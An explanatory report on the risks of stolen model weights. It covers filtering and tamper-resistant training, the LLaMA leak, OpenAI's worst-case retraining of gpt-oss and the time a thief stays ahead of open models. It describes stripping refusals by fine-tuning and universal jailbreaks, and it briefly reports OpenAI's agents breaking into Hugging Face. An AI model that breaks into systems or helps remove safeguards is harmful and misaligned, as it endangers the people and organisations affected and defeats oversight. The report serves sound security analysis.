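Developers have to measure a model's resistance to tampering, because they cannot infer it from the absence of harmful examples in the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that a model trained without any of the harmful examples holds no information about those particular examples. But this does not determine how quickly the model would learn them later, since harmless text may already have taught it most of what it needs. In one experiment, the researchers changed how quickly a model learned without altering its answers or removing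 any more data.

Nobody knows how these results carry over to a leading model. A one-terabyte file with two bytes per weight holds 500 billion weights, more than 70 times as many as the largest model in the table. The trends with size also conflict. Suppression became more effective as models grew, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training.

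### Which subjects a developer can filter

Filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it, possibly because they had not learned to recognise it. Casper and colleagues say that very narrow scientific topics are also difficult to filter, and cite a test in which OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss appeared ineffective.

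Cybersecurity may be the hardest case. A model that can find a security hole to repair it has most of the knowledge an attacker needs, and Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defence as an open problem. In published tests, many of the largest gains from elicitation come from hacking exercises. The knowledge these exercises require overlaps with ordinary programming, so a developer that removed it would damage one of its most valuable products.

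Companies also publish little about what they filter. Several leading developers have said they remove harmful material, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much dangerous knowledge a stolen copy of a current model would lack.

### Training a model to resist tampering

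A developer can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. In *tamper-resistant training*, the developer repeatedly tampers with the model as an attacker would, then adjusts its weights so that the tampering achieves less. If this worked reliably, it would protect a stolen copy against harmful retraining without removing anything from the training data.

Earlier protections of this kind usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, often much sooner. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a well-known method, because it takes a lot of computation and is hard to get right. They also cite two earlier studies in which it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent and less capable in other subjects. They instead tested circuit breaking, including a version with a simulated attacker that they consider similar to TAR. The effect of circuit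 breaking faded quickly, even when they retrained the models for a harmless purpose.

A likely reason is that training at this late stage hides knowledge without erasing it. Much of the model's other ability already depends on the same internal structures, so the developer cannot easily remove one subject from them. Filtered models have less of this problem, which is consistent with their greater resistance in the same tests.

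Late protections can still help when combined with others. Circuit breaking made filtered models more resistant to some attacks, including attempts to draw out the knowledge with example questions. Amazon trains its models to withstand harmful fine-tuning by customers, according to the policy METR quotes. But Amazon can limit and observe the training customers do through its service, and it can't do this with a thief.

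Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make this burdensome. A cost of a few hundred thousand dollars for data and experts might stop a small criminal group, but a state that had already stolen the weights could easily pay it.

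## Evidence from leaked and open models, and how the gap changes with time

As of December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model. Alper reported for Reuters (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, 2026) that few thefts of any model's weights had come to light. US Representative Ro Khanna had just asked five large AI companies for data on every attempt they knew of.

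In October 2026, hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other businesses. Inc. Russia (2026) lists model weights among the data the company said was compromised. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first of two breaches on a criminal group that was after money. Because Fireworks AI hosts open models, the weights were probably customers' fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download.

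The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a victim may not notice or may keep quiet. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, which began in 2019, spies had access to US government departments and large companies for about 14 months before anyone caught them, according to Sella Nevo, director of RAND's Meselson Center, in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*.

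AI companies may be vulnerable to similar attackers. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Security at that level should stop most criminals but perhaps not a state. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had long thought outsiders could obtain sensitive information fairly easily.

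Without a confirmed theft to study, the nearest evidence comes from a model that leaked and from models whose developers published the weights.

### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks.

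LLaMA had only been pretrained, so it could continue text but was poor at following instructions. Within weeks, outsiders had made it run on laptops and follow instructions better. On March 10, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that stores each weight less precisely so that the smaller versions of LLaMA fit on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. The training took 24 chip-hours, about 0.03% of the roughly 82,000 that Meta had used to pretrain the model. At the end of the month, another team released Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations with ChatGPT for about $300.

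In a small blind comparison, the Stanford researchers preferred Alpaca's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about half the time. The comparison overstated how much Alpaca had gained from fine-tuning. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained, like Alpaca, on a stronger model's answers picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap on tasks that their training examples did not cover. Fine-tuning mostly made LLaMA's existing abilities easier to use.

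Meta asked websites to remove the leaked weights, but it could not delete the copies on people's computers, add refusals or filters to those copies, or enforce its licence against people it could not identify. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, with chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, but this did not change the leaked models.

The LLaMA leak shows how cheaply outsiders can improve weights that have had little post-training. Current leading models have had far more, so a thief should expect smaller gains from the same kind of work. The leaked weights were also public, and many people worked on them at once, including researchers who had Meta's permission. A thief who keeps a model secret would have to do this work alone, although general tools such as llama.cpp would still help.

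### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A more recent experiment started from a model with extensive post-training. OpenAI researchers tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company published its weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss but not build a comparable model from scratch.

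The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. It soon refused almost none, and its scores on general tests held up. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions to practise on. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and web access, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

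The retraining raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained model still scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it led on that one by one point. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web access. It remained worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level of danger, and according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

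In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Neither training on a stronger model's successful attempts nor letting the model choose among several possible actions at each step added more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between biology and cybersecurity to what the original model lacked in each. In biology, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding web search. In the cybersecurity tests, the original model never refused, and web search rarely helped. It failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches, even though OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent.

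Wei and colleagues achieved cheap gains on hacking exercises largely by allowing more than one attempt, which helps explain the apparent conflict with these results. OpenAI's scores already counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so the starting score included the easiest gains from repetition. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A thief could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

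A thief with good methods could therefore remove refusals with little loss of capability, but could not rely on making a well-trained model much more capable. This matches METR's tentative conclusion from its work on GPT-4. The gpt-oss evidence is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI could retrain the model however it liked.

The study also has limits. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in finding the model safe. The scaffolds were simple, and the training material included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A test in August 2025 also could not measure what later methods would add. Measuring that would require repeating the study on the same weights with the methods of 2026.

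### How open release differs from theft

Open-weight models show what people do with weights that no developer controls. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

The reassuring results for gpt-oss are weak evidence of how dangerous a stolen flagship model would be, because OpenAI could have kept gpt-oss private if the tests had gone badly. A thief can take a company's most capable model, including one the company considers too dangerous to publish.

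Defenders can also use published weights. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked some of the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A copy stolen in secret helps only the thief, and defenders may not know to prepare for it.

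Most of these differences disappear if the thief publishes the weights. Banerjee thinks in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state is unlikely to do this, because the developer could recognise its own model and the theft would become a diplomatic problem. One way to make the model recognisable is to train it in advance to respond to a secret passphrase.

### A worked example of the gap

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap between a stolen copy and a served model grows. Suppose a thief takes a model on launch day and removes its refusals. With the methods available then, the copy succeeds on 20% of harmful tasks. The developer's safeguards let 10% of harmful attempts through, so a customer trying the same tasks on the served model succeeds 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of the time.

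A year later, better elicitation has raised the copy's success rate to 32%. The developer has tightened the safeguards, which now let through 2% of attempts, so the customer succeeds 0.32 × 0.02 = 0.64% of the time. The thief's success rate is now 50 times the customer's, up from 10 times at launch.

The ratio grew because of the safeguards alone. If s is the model's success rate without safeguards and p is the share of attempts that get through, then:

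ratio = s / (s × p) = 1 / p

Elicitation drops out because it helps the thief and the customer by the same factor. It does raise the thief's own success rate, from 20% to 32%, and most of the difference in percentage points depends on it. The table separates the two effects:

| | Launch | Only elicitation improves | Only safeguards improve | Both improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen copy | 20% | 32% | 20% | 32% |
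| Served model | 2% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.64% |
| Ratio | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Difference (points) | 18 | 28.8 | 19.6 | 31.4 |

A growing ratio can therefore be a good sign. If only the safeguards improve, the customer becomes much less dangerous and the thief no more so. The copy's own success rate matters more than the ratio for the harm a thief could do. The table also shows that if the developer leaves the safeguards unchanged, better elicitation raises the customer's success rate from 2% to 3.2%. To keep it at 2%, the developer would have to cut the share of attempts that get past the safeguards to 2 / 32, or about 6%.

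The calculation assumes that safeguards are equally likely to stop an attempt that would succeed and one that would fail. They may stop more of the serious attempts, because a difficult task takes many requests. If a task takes three requests and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, all three get through only 0.1% of the time. But an average of 10% could also mean that one attacker in ten has a universal jailbreak and gets every request through. That attacker does as well as the thief until the developer fixes the weakness.

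People can also try a task more than once. A customer with a 0.64% chance of success per attempt has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, while the thief has a 98% chance in ten. A patient customer therefore comes much closer to the thief than the ratio of 50 suggests, unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

Another assumption is that elicitation keeps improving. If the copy's success rate grew by the same factor of 1.6 every year, it would reach 51% after two years, 82% after three and an impossible 131% after four. Growth must slow eventually, and on some tasks it may stop within the first year.

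The example also assumes that all elicitation methods are public. If half of the 12-point gain came from methods used only in the developer's own products, the stolen copy would reach 26% and the ratio would fall to about 41. But a thief can retrain the model in ways that no customer can, which raises the ratio.

### SaferAI's forecast

Whether 12 points in a year is realistic depends on how quickly elicitation improves. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (2024), written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks. They had stolen, leaked and open-weight models in mind, since any assessment of those must allow for later improvements.

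They added more methods to those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, for a total of 19 from 2020 to 2023. They estimated each method's compute-equivalent gain on an average task, then combined the gains within each of five types. By late 2023, the combined gains were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

Multiplying the five figures would give a total gain of about 860 million, which is absurd, because the methods overlap. Lifland and colleagues therefore counted the largest gain in full and shrank each of the others with an exponent:

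total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

Here C₀ is the largest gain, C₄ is the smallest, and M represents how well different types of method combine. They guessed that M is 0.6, which brings the total down to about 46,000. They considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which give totals from about 1,200 to 2.4 million.

With M at 0.6, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. With the other values of M, it grew between fourfold and 40-fold a year. Even fourfold is higher than Anthropic's informal estimate of a threefold improvement a year.

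On the mathematics test that Davidson and colleagues used for verifiers, increasing training computation 200-fold added 20 points. By that measure, a tenfold gain equals about 9 points, and the full range is about 5 to 14. The 12 points in the worked example are towards the high end, while METR's 8 points for GPT-4 are close to the middle. The conversion is very rough because a different test would give different numbers.

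Lifland and colleagues cautioned against taking the tenfold figure too seriously. They ran no experiments, and their data came from many different models, whereas a thief would have only one. People also spent more computation on newer methods, which makes progress in the methods look faster than it was. Their list of methods probably leaves out some useful ones, and they guessed that the errors roughly cancel.

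The forecast is least reliable over several years, because there is a limit to how much a fixed model can improve. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. They recommend testing combinations of methods on the same model and tracking its raw scores. Retests since then have mostly compared two set-ups at one point in time, so the yearly rate is still largely a guess.

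### Does a stolen model soon become outdated?

The main objection to worrying about a stolen copy is that newer models soon overtake it. In Banerjee's version, stolen weights add little to what anyone can download if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the leading closed models.

Epoch AI's recent estimate of the lag is about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that it was 4 to 7 months on cybersecurity tasks. Casper and colleagues cite older work that put it at 6 to 12 months. The lag also varies by task. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some leading closed models at rebuilding software from scratch.

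Training a model to match an older one also takes less computation each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the amount needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year between 2023 and 2025, faster than even the tenfold yearly gain in SaferAI's forecast. Both estimates are rough, but together they suggest that a stolen copy falls behind new models even while its own performance improves.

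In his interview, Nevo accepted that a stolen model being overtaken matters if the concern is which country has the best technology, though he thought a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

The reply works against the claim that a stolen model becomes harmless once the leading companies have better ones. It works less well against Banerjee's version. A stolen model that can help with an attack remains dangerous, but the attacker no longer needs it once an open-weight model can give the same help.

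### When theft adds risk beyond open models

How long a thief stays ahead of everyone who uses open models depends on the lag, the date of the theft and the time it takes to get the copy running:

months of advantage = lag + months from theft to release − months of preparation

The lag here runs from the closed model's release to the day an open model matches it. If the thief takes the weights after release, the middle term is negative. With a month of preparation, some possible cases are:

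| Time of theft | Lag (months) | Advantage (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before release | 4 | 9 |
| Day of release | 4 | 3 |
| Day of release | 7 | 6 |
| Three months after release | 4 | 0 |

Later elicitation does little to lengthen the advantage, because people can use the same public methods on open models. Newer models also tend to make better use of large token budgets. In the worked example, the copy improves by one point a month. If it becomes dangerous at 30%, it gets there after ten months, but with a four-month lag, an equally good open model has been available for six months by then. If the copy had started at 27%, it would have reached 30% after three months, a month before the open model caught up.

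With these numbers, better elicitation makes a theft more dangerous only if the model was within four points of the dangerous level, or within seven points if the lag is seven months. After a year, the thief still does 50 times as well as an ordinary customer of the served model, but probably no better than someone who downloads the best open model and removes its refusals.

However, a few months can be enough to do serious damage, because an attacker who finds a flaw in widely used software needs it to stay unrepaired only until the attack is over. The vetted-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic give defenders a head start in finding and repairing flaws, and a thief who takes the model at release removes much of that head start.

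Banerjee makes an exception to his argument for unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally to speed up its research, a thief could do the same, and might build better models instead of waiting for the stolen one to fall behind. His example is a lagging country that steals a model that could make AI research five times as fast.

The lag could also grow. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which does not require the original model's weights. If American companies get better at preventing distillation, open models may fall further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable.

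It is unclear how much difference this would make. OpenAI has accused people linked to Moonshot AI of extracting its models' hidden reasoning on a large scale, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026). But the campaign began on July 1, 2026, and intensified later that month, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, so most of that material probably came too late to help with K3. The company may have obtained other material earlier.

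The lag may also be longer for dangerous abilities than for general ones. A developer that finds its model close to a dangerous level can withhold the weights, as OpenAI could have done with gpt-oss. If every capable developer did so, open models would stop just short of dangerous abilities, and a stolen copy could keep its advantage for years.

If developers keep releasing open models, theft adds less risk, but only because everyone gets the same abilities. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little to the last. They therefore recommend judging a model by how much harm it could do as well as by how it compares with those already available.
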